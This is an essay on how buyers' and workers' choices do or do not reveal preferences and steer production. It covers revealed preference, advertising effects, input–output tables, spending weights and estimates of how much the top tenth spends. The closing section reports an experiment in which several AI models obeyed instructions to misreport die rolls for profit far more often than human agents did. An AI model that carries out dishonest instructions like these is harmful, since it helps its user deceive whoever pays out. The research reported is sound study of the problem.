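The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that even a perfectly consistent shopper's choices may not show what is good for her, because the same purchase can come from *sympathy* or *commitment*. If the poverty of coffee pickers upsets her, and she feels better when she pays more for fair-trade coffee, she acts out of sympathy, and the purchase improves her own life. If she pays more because she thinks it wrong to profit from low wages, and would do so even if it made her worse off, she acts out of commitment.

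Social norms can also make choices a misleading guide to preferences. In his later work, Sen describes a polite guest who refuses the last piece of fruit in a bowl but would take one if there were two. She likes fruit but doesn't want to be rude, so her choices make her seem to prefer nothing to a piece of fruit and also a piece of fruit to nothing.

Defenders of revealed preference usually reply that a preference is a ranking that takes everything into account, including morals and manners. On this view, the buyer of fair-trade coffee prefers it for moral reasons, and the guest is consistent because taking the last piece is a different option from taking one of two. Some, such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, add that economics is about predicting choices, so economists don't need to know the motives behind them.

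The reply is reasonable, but if we can redescribe the options after the fact, the coffee and tea shopper is consistent too, because tea on a Monday is a different good from tea on a Tuesday. Hutt's idea of consumers' sovereignty had the same problem when he let it include producers who please themselves. Redescription is useful only when there is independent evidence that people care about the difference, as there is with good manners.

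Sen's objection undermines the inference that people are better off because they bought something. It matters less for the claim that consumers guide production, since they can do so through their commitments. Buying fair-trade coffee changes what farmers grow and how they treat pickers, whatever the buyer's motive.

### Wishing one had chosen otherwise

People also make choices they try to stop themselves from making. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song report a randomised experiment with American smartphone users. They paid one group to spend less time on social media and other tempting apps for a few weeks, and gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits. The paid group kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Those with the tool also cut their use, although nobody paid them to and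 they could leave the limits off.

Someone who wanted to use an app for exactly as long as she did would have no reason to set a limit. The researchers combined these results with a model of habit and temptation, and estimated that self-control problems account for a substantial part of the time people spend on social media. The estimate depends on the assumption that a person judges better when she sets the limit than an hour later, when she wants to keep scrolling. That is plausible for someone who repeatedly sets limits and regrets breaking them. But people also make plans that are too strict, and a diet drawn up on New Year's Day may not be the best guide to what a person wants to eat.

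The two choices in this case conflict. If the company can see only the minutes of use, it will conclude that she wanted all of them, which is a problem for any service that measures what people like by their engagement.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three co-authors asked American university students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a few weeks while other students stayed on. They then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would themselves pay, to have everyone at their university leave, including them. The typical user wanted to be paid to leave on their own, but many would have paid for everyone to leave. In surveys, some people who owned luxury-brand products said they would prefer a world without the brand.

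One ranking can explain these seemingly inconsistent answers. Suppose a student likes it best when nobody is on the app, next best when everybody is, and least when everybody is except her. Her friends are already on it, so she joins. Her choice reveals that she prefers joining to being left out, but not how she ranks either against a world without the app, because she couldn't choose that world. Revealed preference compares a choice only with the alternatives available to the buyer.

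The students had to imagine a campus that none of them had seen, so the exact sums they named deserve some caution. But whatever the sums, when a product makes life worse for people who go without it, more customers can mean that fewer people are happy it exists.

### Do producers create the wants they serve?

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the Canadian-American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that firms create many of people's wants, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the *dependence effect*. Galbraith held that if a company makes people want a new car and then sells it to them, the fact that they want the car doesn't justify making it.

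Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, the main exceptions being food, shelter and sex. People would not want to read novels if nobody wrote any, but that doesn't make literature worthless or mean that novelists control their readers. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence consumers, but each competes with others to do so, so no single producer can decide what people will want.

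Hayek is right that a want can matter even if someone else created it. This defeats Galbraith's argument if the argument is about where wants come from. His argument is stronger if it is about control, because a company that could create as much demand as it liked would be guiding its customers rather than following them. Whether companies can do this is an empirical question that depends partly on how well advertising works.

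Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of hundreds of established brands of groceries and other packaged goods in the US. Firms advertise more when they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales with advertising would be misleading. Instead, they compared neighbouring areas on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar households see different numbers of adverts. They measured the effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.1, for example, a brand that advertised 10% more would sell about 1% more.

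The typical advertising elasticity was far below 0.1, and for many brands the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Most brands appeared to lose money on the last adverts they bought. Firms would probably not spend so much on adverts with so little effect if they could create demand at will.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a firm can make people buy its brand of crisps by advertising it more. They don't show whether decades of advertising by all the crisp makers have led people to eat more crisps, which is closer to what Galbraith meant. Adverts for rival brands may cancel out in the sales figures but together still encourage a culture of snacking. The results also may not apply to new products, because people can't want something they have never heard of. They may not apply to sales assistants either, human or software, because a television advert is a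 much cruder tool than an assistant that can respond to the customer.

### Who is not part of the purchase

Even a well-informed buyer who gets what she wants pays only the costs that others can charge her for. Suppose she values a bag of coffee at £4.50 and buys it for £4, which covers everything the farmer, the shipper and the shop spent on it. She is 50p better off. But if the farm washes its beans in a river and the dirty water does £1 of damage to a village downstream, the purchase leaves people 50p worse off in total. Economists call such harm to third parties an *externality*.

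The villagers have preferences about the river, but the price of coffee doesn't reflect them. A tax of £1 a bag would change that by raising the price to £5, which the buyer wouldn't pay. But a government has to set the tax, and to do that it has to find out what the damage to the river is worth.

Researchers can use purchases to estimate how much people value something that isn't sold on its own, such as quiet. For example, they compare the prices of similar houses near an airport and far from it. This works only where people can move away from the noise and can afford to. A poor family that stays under the flight path may hate the noise as much as the people who left.

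The villagers might also reveal their preference for clean water by buying filters. National accountants would count the filters as household consumption, so the damage to the river would raise the share of output that households buy.

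## How spending steers production, and whose spending counts

A purchase earns the seller money even if it is poor evidence of what the buyer wants, and the seller will usually try to earn more. In 2018 American cafés ran short of oat milk, which baristas liked because it froths well. Oatly, the Swedish company that supplied many of the cafés, could not make enough, and resellers listed cartons online at several times the usual price. Oatly opened a factory in New Jersey the following year, and bigger food companies brought out their own oat milks.

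### From a shortage to more fields of oats

Suppose a carton costs £1.50 to make, including an ordinary return for the factory's owners, and sells for £1.50. Then more people want it. The makers cannot produce much more this month, so the price rises to £2 and they earn an extra 50p on each carton. They add night shifts, even though overtime makes those cartons more expensive to produce. Other firms notice the profit and build factories. All of them order more oats, so mills offer farmers a better price, and some farmers sow oats instead of barley.

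As the new cartons reach the shops, the price falls back towards £1.50, though it may settle a little higher if good oat land is scarce. Many more fields now grow oats, even though the final price is close to the first. In practice, sellers often leave the price alone for a while and learn about the extra demand from empty shelves and unfilled orders.

Firms can also build too much capacity, because each responds to the same high profits without knowing how many others will. Oatly later dropped plans for factories in Texas and England and closed one in Singapore.

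Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains why the barley farmer doesn't need to know about baristas. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek thought no planner could collect it all before it went out of date. In his example, the price of tin rises because someone finds a new use for it or a mine closes. Buyers then use less tin or switch to something else, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

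Prices save a great deal of communication because producers can respond to them without knowing why they changed, but the reasons sometimes matter. A price can rise because many people badly need something or because a few people have a lot of money to spend on it, and a producer who looks only at the price will respond the same way to both.

### Tracing a purchase back to its inputs

Consumer spending also affects firms that never sell to consumers. The economist Wassily Leontief worked out how to trace these connections, and in 1936 he published a table of what American industries bought from one another.

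Take an economy with two industries, food and fuel. Each £1 of food requires 20p of fuel, for tractors and lorries. Each £1 of fuel requires 10p of food, because some of the fuel is ethanol made from maize. Write *F* and *E* for the total output of food and fuel, and *f* and *e* for the amounts that final buyers take. Then

*F* = 0.1*E* + *f*

*E* = 0.2*F* + *e*

Now households buy £98 million more food and the same amount of fuel. Growing that food takes £19.6 million of fuel, making the fuel takes £1.96 million of maize, growing the maize takes another £0.39 million of fuel, and so on in ever smaller amounts. Solving the equations adds up all the rounds, giving a rise of £100 million in food output and £20 million in fuel output. With more industries, economists put the input requirements in a matrix *A* and solve for all the outputs using **x** = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹**d**, where **x** lists the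 outputs, **d** lists final purchases and *I* is the identity matrix.

After paying for fuel, the food industry has 80p left from each £1 of sales, and this goes to its workers and owners and to the government in tax. The fuel industry has 90p left. On the extra output, these amounts come to £80 million and £18 million. The total of £98 million is exactly what households spent, which is why statisticians can measure GDP by adding up either final purchases or incomes.

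Leontief's method supports one part of the claim by Kulveit and his co-authors. The fuel company sold its extra £20 million of fuel entirely to farms and food firms, but it would have sold none of it without the households' spending. But the method cannot show whether consumers are in charge, because the farms would have needed just as much fuel if an army had bought the £98 million of food. It also assumes that producers use inputs in fixed proportions, so it doesn't account for a farmer driving less when diesel prices rise.

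### Market size and new drugs

An input–output table covers products that firms already know how to make. To find out whether demand also affects what they invent, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied the American drug industry in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). They used changes in the age of the population, which drug companies do not cause. Comparing research with sales would have been misleading, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. As the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank, in relative terms, for drugs that younger people take.

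Acemoglu and Linn estimated the potential market for each type of drug from the ages of its users and the size and income of those age groups. They compared these estimates with the new drugs that regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% larger potential market brought roughly 4–6% more new drugs.

That is a very large response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), by Pierre Dubois and three co-authors, used sales data from several countries and estimated a much smaller one, with a market 1% larger bringing only about a quarter of 1% more new drugs. It is fairly certain that larger markets bring more new drugs, but not how many more. Demand also can't produce a drug that scientists don't know how to make. There has been an enormous potential market for a drug that reverses Alzheimer's disease for decades, but no such drug exists.

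### Orders inside firms

Once a price rise reaches a company, the people inside it mostly follow instructions rather than prices, as the British economist Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). A worker usually changes departments because a manager told him to, whatever has happened to relative prices. Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well, and answered that using a market is costly, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each job. A firm tends to grow until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

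To convey how much economic activity happens inside firms, the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars in *Organizations and Markets* (1991). The visitor's telescope shows firms in green and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines, and would probably not call this a market economy.

Oat milk drinkers influenced where Oatly put its factory and who worked nights there indirectly, through the company's results, which arrive late and reflect many decisions at once. A firm that earns plenty from one product can keep making another that few people want, sometimes for years, though competition shortens that time. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored management practices at 732 manufacturers in the US, Britain,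 France and Germany and found that very badly run firms were more common where competition was weak.

So customers limit what managers can do, but less tightly when a firm has few rivals. This weakens the claim that preferences guide the economy in any detail. It also means that automation inside firms changes less than it might seem to. People who buy oat milk never chose the production schedule, so replacing the person who sets it with software leaves them as much influence as before, provided the firm still loses money when they stop buying.

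### Why richer buyers count for more

Managers respond to customers' money, so a customer with more money has more influence. A person's *spending weight* is the influence her preferences have on what firms produce, which is proportional to what she spends. Suppose A spends half of her income of 80 on good X, while B spends a tenth of her income of 20 on it.

| | Incomes of 80 and 20 | Incomes of 50 and 50 |
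|---|---|---|
| A spends on X | 40 | 25 |
| B spends on X | 2 | 5 |
| X receives, out of 100 | 42 | 30 |

Nobody's tastes differ between the two columns. X gets 40% more in the unequal economy because the person who likes it is the one with the money. (The example assumes that A and B would keep spending the same fractions if their incomes changed, which real people often don't.)

Unequal incomes matter here only because A and B want different things. If both spent 30% of their income on X, X would receive 30 however the income was divided between them. In the US, high earners' tastes therefore count for more in some industries than in others. Gindelsky and Martin (2024) combined official data on income and consumption in *The Polarization of Personal Saving*. By their figures, the tenth of households with the highest after-tax incomes accounted for 16.3% of spending on groceries in 2017,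 but 26.5% of spending on restaurants and hotels.

The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi stated the general result in 1960. Assume competitive markets, no externalities, and people who get less satisfaction from each extra unit of a good as they consume more of it. The market then reaches the same outcome as a planner who maximises

*α*₁*u*₁(**x**₁) + *α*₂*u*₂(**x**₂) + … + *α*ₙ*u*ₙ(**x**ₙ)

within the limits of what the economy can produce. Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility, **x**ᵢ is what she consumes, and *α*ᵢ is the weight on her utility. The weight equals 1/*λ*ᵢ, where *λ*ᵢ is the extra utility she would get from one more pound. A pound usually makes less difference to someone who already has a lot of them, so a richer person has a smaller *λ* and a larger weight.

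In the example, suppose A's utility is ½ ln *x* + ½ ln *y* and B's is 0.1 ln *x* + 0.9 ln *y*, where *x* is the amount of X each person consumes and *y* is the amount of everything else. Each will then divide spending in the proportions assumed above. With these utilities, the value of an extra pound is 1 divided by income, so the weights equal the incomes, 80 and 20. Suppose also that the economy can make 100 units in total, each costing £1. A planner who maximised 80*u*_A + 20*u*_B would give A 40 units of X and 40 of other goods, and B 2 units of X and 18 of other goods. Production of X would again be 42 units, compared with 30 if the weights were equal.

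We can conclude from the theorem that the market treats A's happiness as four times as important as B's only if we also assume that the same utility number stands for the same amount of happiness in both people. The units of utility are arbitrary, so doubling all the numbers in A's utility function would halve her weight and leave what everyone consumes unchanged. Spending weights avoid this problem because they are in pounds.

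A defender of the market might reply that if other people paid A 80 for her work, she earned her larger say over production by producing what they wanted. That is a reasonable defence of wages in a competitive market, but it works less well for inherited wealth, or for someone whose land happened to be near a new railway station. Whether or not the money was earned, the weights depend on what people own and what their work sells for, and they would change if machines took over most paid work.

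Economists have sometimes used Negishi's weights on purpose. Some models of climate policy divide the world into regions and look for the policy that maximises total welfare. With equal weights on people, that policy includes huge transfers from rich countries to poor ones, regardless of what it does about carbon. Negishi weights prevent this by making a dollar count the same everywhere. Elizabeth Stanton, an American economist, objected in 2011 that this approach treats the existing distribution of income as given while appearing neutral about it.

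Drug research shows how weighting preferences by spending can affect production. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues reported in 2002 that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases and tuberculosis. These diseases killed millions of people a year. Most of the patients were poor and had little to spend on drugs, though they presumably wanted to survive as much as anyone else.

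### How much the top tenth spends

Many news reports have said that the richest tenth of Americans account for half of consumer spending, a figure that comes from the research firm Moody's Analytics. According to the property news site GlobeSt, Moody's put the share of the top tenth, households making $250,000 a year or more, at 49.7% in February 2025, up from about 36% thirty years earlier. The Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households what they buy, gives the top tenth only 22.9% for 2024.

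Moody's has since changed its method to account for taxes and now has a lower estimate, 45.8% for 2025, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives. That is still twice the other estimate.

#### Working backwards from saving

According to Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, Moody's calculates each income group's spending, which it doesn't observe, by subtracting the group's estimated saving from its disposable income. The firm estimates that saving from Federal Reserve data on financial flows and on who owns which assets. Any error in income or saving therefore ends up in the spending figure. The Federal Reserve surveys families' wealth only every three years. It estimates wealth between surveys by interpolation and after the latest survey by forecasting, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

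Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, objected to the figure of 45.8% for the top tenth's share of spending, according to Advisor Perspectives. Most estimates give the top tenth between 30% and 37% of disposable income, and its share of spending should be lower still, because people with high incomes save a larger share of them. If the top tenth gets 37%, and American households together save 5% of their disposable income, the top tenth would have to spend 118% of its disposable income to do 45.8% of the spending, while everyone else saved 18%.

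Disposable income leaves out capital gains, so a rich family can spend more than its income by selling shares or borrowing against them, and some do. But for the 45% estimate to be right, this would have to be normal among top earners, and the other nine-tenths would have to be much thriftier than they appear in any survey. Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimates, told Bloomberg he wouldn't "die on the hill" of 45%. He is more confident that the share has risen.

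#### Asking people what they bought

The Consumer Expenditure Survey has the opposite problem. Horwich reports that it now captures less than 60% of the household consumption in the national accounts. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since the survey leaves out health care that employers and the government pay for. But people also forget or choose not to mention some purchases, and gambling losses and alcohol are among the worst-reported items. The rich are especially reluctant to take part. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, note that the top fifth has about 47% of income in this survey and 60% in the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which makes a special effort to include wealthy families.

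The missing spending could not easily bring the survey into line with Moody's. If the survey captures 60% of consumption and the top tenth accounted for 22.9% of that, the top tenth would have to account for 80% of the missing spending to reach 45.8% of the total. But much of the missing spending is health care, which people at all income levels receive. To reach 28%, the top tenth would need only 36% of the missing spending, which is much more plausible.

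#### The official accounts

BLS and BEA have tried to correct the survey by making its totals match the national accounts. BLS's *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* first sorts survey purchases into the national accounts' categories. It then adds estimates of spending the survey misses, including employers' health insurance payments, and raises the spending of the top 5% of spenders to allow for under-reporting. Finally, it scales up each of about 150 categories to match its official total.

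The adjustment at the top is partly guesswork. BLS assumes that spending in the top group follows a *Pareto distribution*, in which the fraction of the group spending more than *s* is (*m*/*s*)^*a*, where *m* is the group's minimum. Gindelsky and Martin set *a* to 2, so a quarter of the group spends more than twice the minimum. If *a* were 1.7, that fraction would be 31%, and they calculate that the top 1%'s share of total consumption would be over three percentage points higher.

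The result also depends on whether households are ranked by spending or by income. In Gindelsky and Martin's figures for 2017, the tenth of households that spent the most accounted for 27.6% of all consumption, after adjusting for household size, while the tenth with the highest disposable incomes accounted for 21.4%. These are often different households. A retired couple living on savings can spend a lot with little income, and a family that buys a car may be among the top spenders for just that year. In 2023, according to BEA, 4.3% of households were in the top tenth for both.

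The 21.4% figure is probably too low. Income and spending come from separate surveys, so Gindelsky and Martin gave each household in the income survey the spending of a similar household in the spending survey. They acknowledge that this can understate how closely income and spending are related. One sign of this is that the top 1% of earners seem to spend less on average than the top 5% ($222,249 against $245,219). They matched households within tenths of the income distribution, so a household with $1.3 million a year could be given the spending of one with a fifth of that income. BEA's figures for 2023 likewise imply that the top tenth saved 47% of its disposable income and the top 1% saved 86%, which seems too high.

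The newest evidence comes from a Federal Reserve note published on 9 October, *Measuring Spending in the Survey of Consumer Finances* (Devens, 2026). The Hong Kong columnist 城北徐公, in *財經視野｜美國前1%家庭坐擁32.5%財富 誰來消費？*, reports that a Federal Reserve study of that date, based on the same survey, attributes about 28% of consumption to the top tenth of households, ranked by either income or wealth. This is hard to reconcile with Moody's figure, because surveys are usually criticised for missing the rich, and this one is designed to include them.

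| Estimate | Who is in the top tenth | Share of spending | Average spending per household, compared with the other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gindelsky and Martin, 2017 | Highest disposable incomes | 21.4% | 2.5 times |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey, 2024 | Highest incomes before tax | 22.9% | 2.7 times |
| Gindelsky and Martin, 2017 | Biggest spenders | 27.6% | 3.4 times |
| Federal Reserve study, 2026 | Highest incomes, or most wealth | About 28% | 3.5 times |
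| Moody's Analytics, 2025 | Highest incomes | 45.8% | 7.6 times |

The top tenth of households probably does between a quarter and a third of the spending, and "half" is almost certainly wrong. On that estimate, an average household in the top tenth spends three to four and a half times as much as an average household outside it. Horwich notes that the poorer half of households did less than 30% of the spending in the 2024 survey.

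It is less clear whether the share has grown. In the BLS accounts it was 26.3% in 2000 and 25.7% in 2023. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, likewise estimates that the top fifth's share has been stable at 40% for 25 years. But if BLS assumes the same Pareto curve for the biggest spenders every year, its figures would hardly change if their spending grew faster than everyone else's. Hoham and Yang used the Moody's method with a correction for taxes and found a modest rise in the top fifth's share, from 53% in the 1990s to 57% between 2020 and mid-2025. Their levels are open to Levy's objection, but the trend is at least plausible because high earners' incomes have grown. According to the research group Equitable Growth, the top tenth's share of disposable income in 2024 was the largest since BEA's series began in 2000.

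### New products for richer buyers

When high earners' spending grows faster than everyone else's, the things they buy can become relatively cheaper, not more expensive as one might expect. The French economist Xavier Jaravel found this pattern in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019), using barcode data on American purchases of groceries and other packaged goods from 2004 to 2015. Prices rose about 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, a gap of roughly 7.5% over 11 years. The annual difference was about 0.88 points after counting the benefit of having more products to choose from.

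His explanation follows the same steps as the oat milk boom. As richer households had more to spend, firms brought out more products for them. Competition from these new products held down the prices of similar existing ones, while makers of cheap basics faced fewer new rivals.

Firms might instead have found it easier to invent things that rich people like. To rule this out, Jaravel used population changes, much as Acemoglu and Linn had done. Some groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age and education, grew faster than others, and each group had its own shopping habits, so he could predict which products would gain customers for reasons unrelated to new inventions. Where he predicted more demand, firms introduced more products, and prices of existing ones rose more slowly. He estimated that this process explained more than half of the difference in inflation between rich and poor.

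The gap was smaller, at about 0.37 points a year, when he counted everything households buy, including rent and petrol. Poorer shoppers can also buy the new products, and some get cheaper with time. But households with less to spend get a smaller share of what shops already sell, and fewer firms will try to invent better versions of the things they want.

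## How workers' values shape what is produced

People with little money to spend can still affect production through the work they agree to do. A cigarette company needs people willing to make cigarettes as well as people to smoke them, and it has to pay workers more if they would rather do something else. Kulveit and colleagues rely on choices like this one when they argue that human preferences guide the economy through labour as well as shopping. Once workers take a job, they also make many smaller choices about how carefully to work and what they will refuse to do.

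### The price of objectionable work

Adam Smith thought that opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public looked down on them. If that prejudice faded, he expected more people to take up singing and the pay to fall. The American economist Sherwin Rosen developed this idea into the theory of *equalising differences*. Pay adjusts until the last worker a firm needs finds its job just as attractive, all things considered, as her other options. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, use a simple version, in which a worker accepts a job if

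*w* − *c* − *θi* ≥ *u*.

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the effort, *i* is how immoral people consider the work, *θ* is how much this worker minds, and *u* is what she would get elsewhere.

Suppose a cigarette factory needs 300 workers in a town where similar jobs pay £15 an hour. A hundred people would work there for £15 because they have no objection to cigarettes. Another hundred want £1 an hour extra, the next hundred want £2, and so on. The factory has to pay £17 to fill all 300 jobs, and if it pays everyone the same, the workers with no objection get the extra £2 as well. To expand to 400 workers, it would have to pay them all £18. The wage bill would rise from £5,100 an hour to £7,200, so each new worker would in effect cost £21 an hour.

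The factory makes 1,000 cartons of cigarettes an hour and spends £4,900 an hour on everything except labour. A new machine can do any of the 300 jobs for £16 an hour.

| Who does the work | Cost of workers and machines per hour | Cost per carton |
|---|---|---|
| 300 workers at £17 | £5,100 | £10.00 |
| 300 machines at £16 | £4,800 | £9.70 |
| 100 workers at £15 and 200 machines at £16 | £4,700 | £9.60 |
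| 300 workers at £15, if nobody objected | £4,500 | £9.40 |

The workers' objections add 60p to the cost of a carton, much as a tax would, and if the factory passes this on, people smoke a little less. The machine isn't worth using for an ordinary employer paying £15 an hour, but it is for the cigarette factory, which has to pay a premium. The theory therefore predicts that automation will come earlier to work that people dislike. The factory can also eliminate the premium without replacing everybody, because once machines do 200 of the jobs, it can fill the remaining third with people who don't mind the work.

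When machines take over work that is merely unpleasant, such as cleaning sewers, the wage premium for doing it disappears, and the only apparent losers are the workers who earned it. But when people object to work because it harms others, machines leave the harm in place and remove a labor cost that had limited it.

### What people give up for work they like

Many unpleasant jobs pay badly, which seems to contradict Rosen. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) opens with American survey data in which people with irregular schedules earned about 8% less than similar workers, while people with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10% more. This is probably because employers offer both good pay and good conditions to the people they most want, and surveys don't record everything that makes someone worth hiring.

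To get round this, Mas and Pallais advertised call-centre jobs in 68 American metropolitan areas and had about 7,000 applicants choose between a nine-to-five, Monday-to-Friday office job and one with a different arrangement. They varied the difference in pay at random. On average, applicants would give up 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice, and 8% for the option of working from home. Most would give up nothing for the freedom to set their own hours. About a quarter of the applicants apparently weren't paying attention to the job descriptions, and the estimates allow for this.

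Almost 40% of applicants would have refused the employer's schedule even for 25% more pay, mainly because they didn't want to work evenings and weekends. A call centre that opens on Sundays can hire from the other 60%, so its wages reflect how much the last person it hired minds Sunday work. We can learn very little from those wages about the people who would never apply.

Some people also accept less money for work they find interesting. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists finishing postdoctoral positions who had several job offers. Firms that let their scientists publish research offered about 25% less on average. This discount appears only when comparing offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Part of the discount may be an investment, since publishing helps a scientist get her next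 job. Whatever the motive, firms that allow publication can pay scientists less, which makes it cheaper to produce research that others can read.

These studies look at one job feature at a time. Sorkin (2018), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, instead used American administrative records to rank employers by where their workers went next. If 30 people leave a bank for a lower-paying university and only 10 go the other way, the university probably offers something they value more than the money. The method combines all such moves into one ranking, adjusting for layoffs and for differences in how heavily firms recruit. Sorkin estimates that over half of the variation in earnings between firms compensates for differences in conditions.

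This is good evidence that workers care about much more than money, but the moves don't show what else matters to them. The university may offer a worthy mission or just a shorter commute, and only the mission has much to do with whether workers approve of what their employer makes.

Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Polarizing Corporations*, tested approval more directly. Working with Catho, a large Brazilian job site, they asked job seekers to rate invented job adverts, and Catho used the ratings to find them real vacancies. Some adverts mentioned the firm's good environmental, social or governance record, which on average raised a job's appeal by as much as a pay rise of about 10%. Environmental practices and an outside certificate had the strongest effects, while social or governance practices had no clear effect on their own. *Polarization, Purpose and Profit* (Ferreira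 and Nikolowa, 2026) cites similar evidence from actual pay. Krueger, Metzger and Wu found that workers earn 9% less at firms in more sustainable sectors.

The average in Brazil hides a large difference between skilled and unskilled workers. Colonnelli and colleagues combined the ratings with employment records and estimated that skilled workers valued a good record at about 16% of their pay, and unskilled workers at 1.4%. Unskilled workers may care less about the environment, but it is at least as likely that they can't afford to give up pay. Workers with better options have more influence on which firms can hire cheaply, just as richer buyers have more influence on what shops sell.

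### Who takes immoral work

Schneider and colleagues tested whether immoral work pays more by asking people in Switzerland to rate how moral or immoral various industries were, then comparing the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. Weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and consumer credit were among the poorly rated industries. Wages were between 7.4% and 14.8% higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. They adjusted for age, experience and several other characteristics, but tobacco and finance may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

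They therefore also set up small labour markets in a laboratory. In the first experiment, 240 participants in groups of six competed for jobs writing advice. In some groups the advice was honest. In others, workers had to recommend an option that would cost the reader money and take a malaria treatment away from a UNICEF donation, while assuring the reader that it would do the opposite. Wages for honest advice settled at around 2.90 Swiss francs a job. Wages for dishonest advice were about 2.58 francs higher on average, and the gap grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who refused the work could see how much others earned from it. Participants who had told the truth in an earlier game offered to do the dishonest work 62% of the time, while those who had lied offered 91% of the time.

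People might refuse such work because they want less harm to happen, or because they don't want to be the one who does it. The second experiment, with 354 participants, separated these motives. The job was to spread a false claim about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which most participants regarded as unethical. Refusing the job prevented no harm, because a computer would fill any job that nobody took. A worker who took it could reduce the harm by giving up 0.20 francs to move a smaller donation.

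Someone who cared only about the consequences should therefore have wanted the job. But participants who had been honest in the earlier game were 21.5 percentage points less likely to do it than those who had lied, and wages were again higher than for harmless work. The harmful work therefore went more often to people who were less likely to limit the harm once hired. Across the harmful jobs and a set of comparable beneficial ones, honest participants gave up money for a better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others.

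The researchers were surprised that workers in harmful jobs paid to reduce the harm more often than workers in beneficial jobs paid to increase the benefit. The workers in harmful jobs were earning more, so they may simply have felt able to afford it.

### What employees can do once they have the job

Employers depend on workers' discretion because they can't write down everything they want. Unions have long exploited this by *working to rule*, which means following the rulebook exactly and doing nothing else. Output usually falls, sometimes almost as much as in a strike. Employees can also report what they see. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to federal regulators about its unreliable results. Inspectors found serious problems, and the company eventually closed.

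Protests by Google's staff changed one company decision but not another. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it soon publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract, fired 28 people within days, and fired more soon afterwards.

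One plausible reason for the difference is that far more people took part in 2018. Google was also competing fiercely for AI researchers then, whereas by 2024 it had been cutting thousands of jobs. Even the 2018 success did little to change what the Defense Department got, because other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with Maven. In 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. Staff can often make a project slower or more expensive, but they can stop it only if the people who could replace them also refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of pressure, since a harmful industry could easily get capable AI systems to do the work.

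### Asking a machine to cheat

Experiments can test whether AI workers would refuse anything. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied both the people who give instructions and the people or machines that carry them out in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one US cent per point reported. Telling the truth paid 35 cents, and reporting a six every time paid 60.

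In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Those who used the program gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program, following a rule the participant wrote for each number | About 75% |
| By a program, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
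| By a program, using a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave nearly the same results, although participants could choose whether to delegate and only about half did. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to give explicit instructions to cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards "profit" can leave the details to the program instead of writing a rule that turns a one into a six, which is plainly lying.

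The figure for the dial may exaggerate how dishonest people were. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the size of the reported rolls, but random settings would have raised the reported rolls too. This objection applies less to the results for rules and examples.

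In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, once for a human agent and once for a machine. They asked for cheating about equally often in both cases, and they described about a quarter of their own instructions as dishonest. About half of the human agents told to cheat as much as possible reported the rolls honestly instead, although they would have earned more by obeying. In contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the time. The results changed little when machines got the instructions written for humans and humans got those written for machines.

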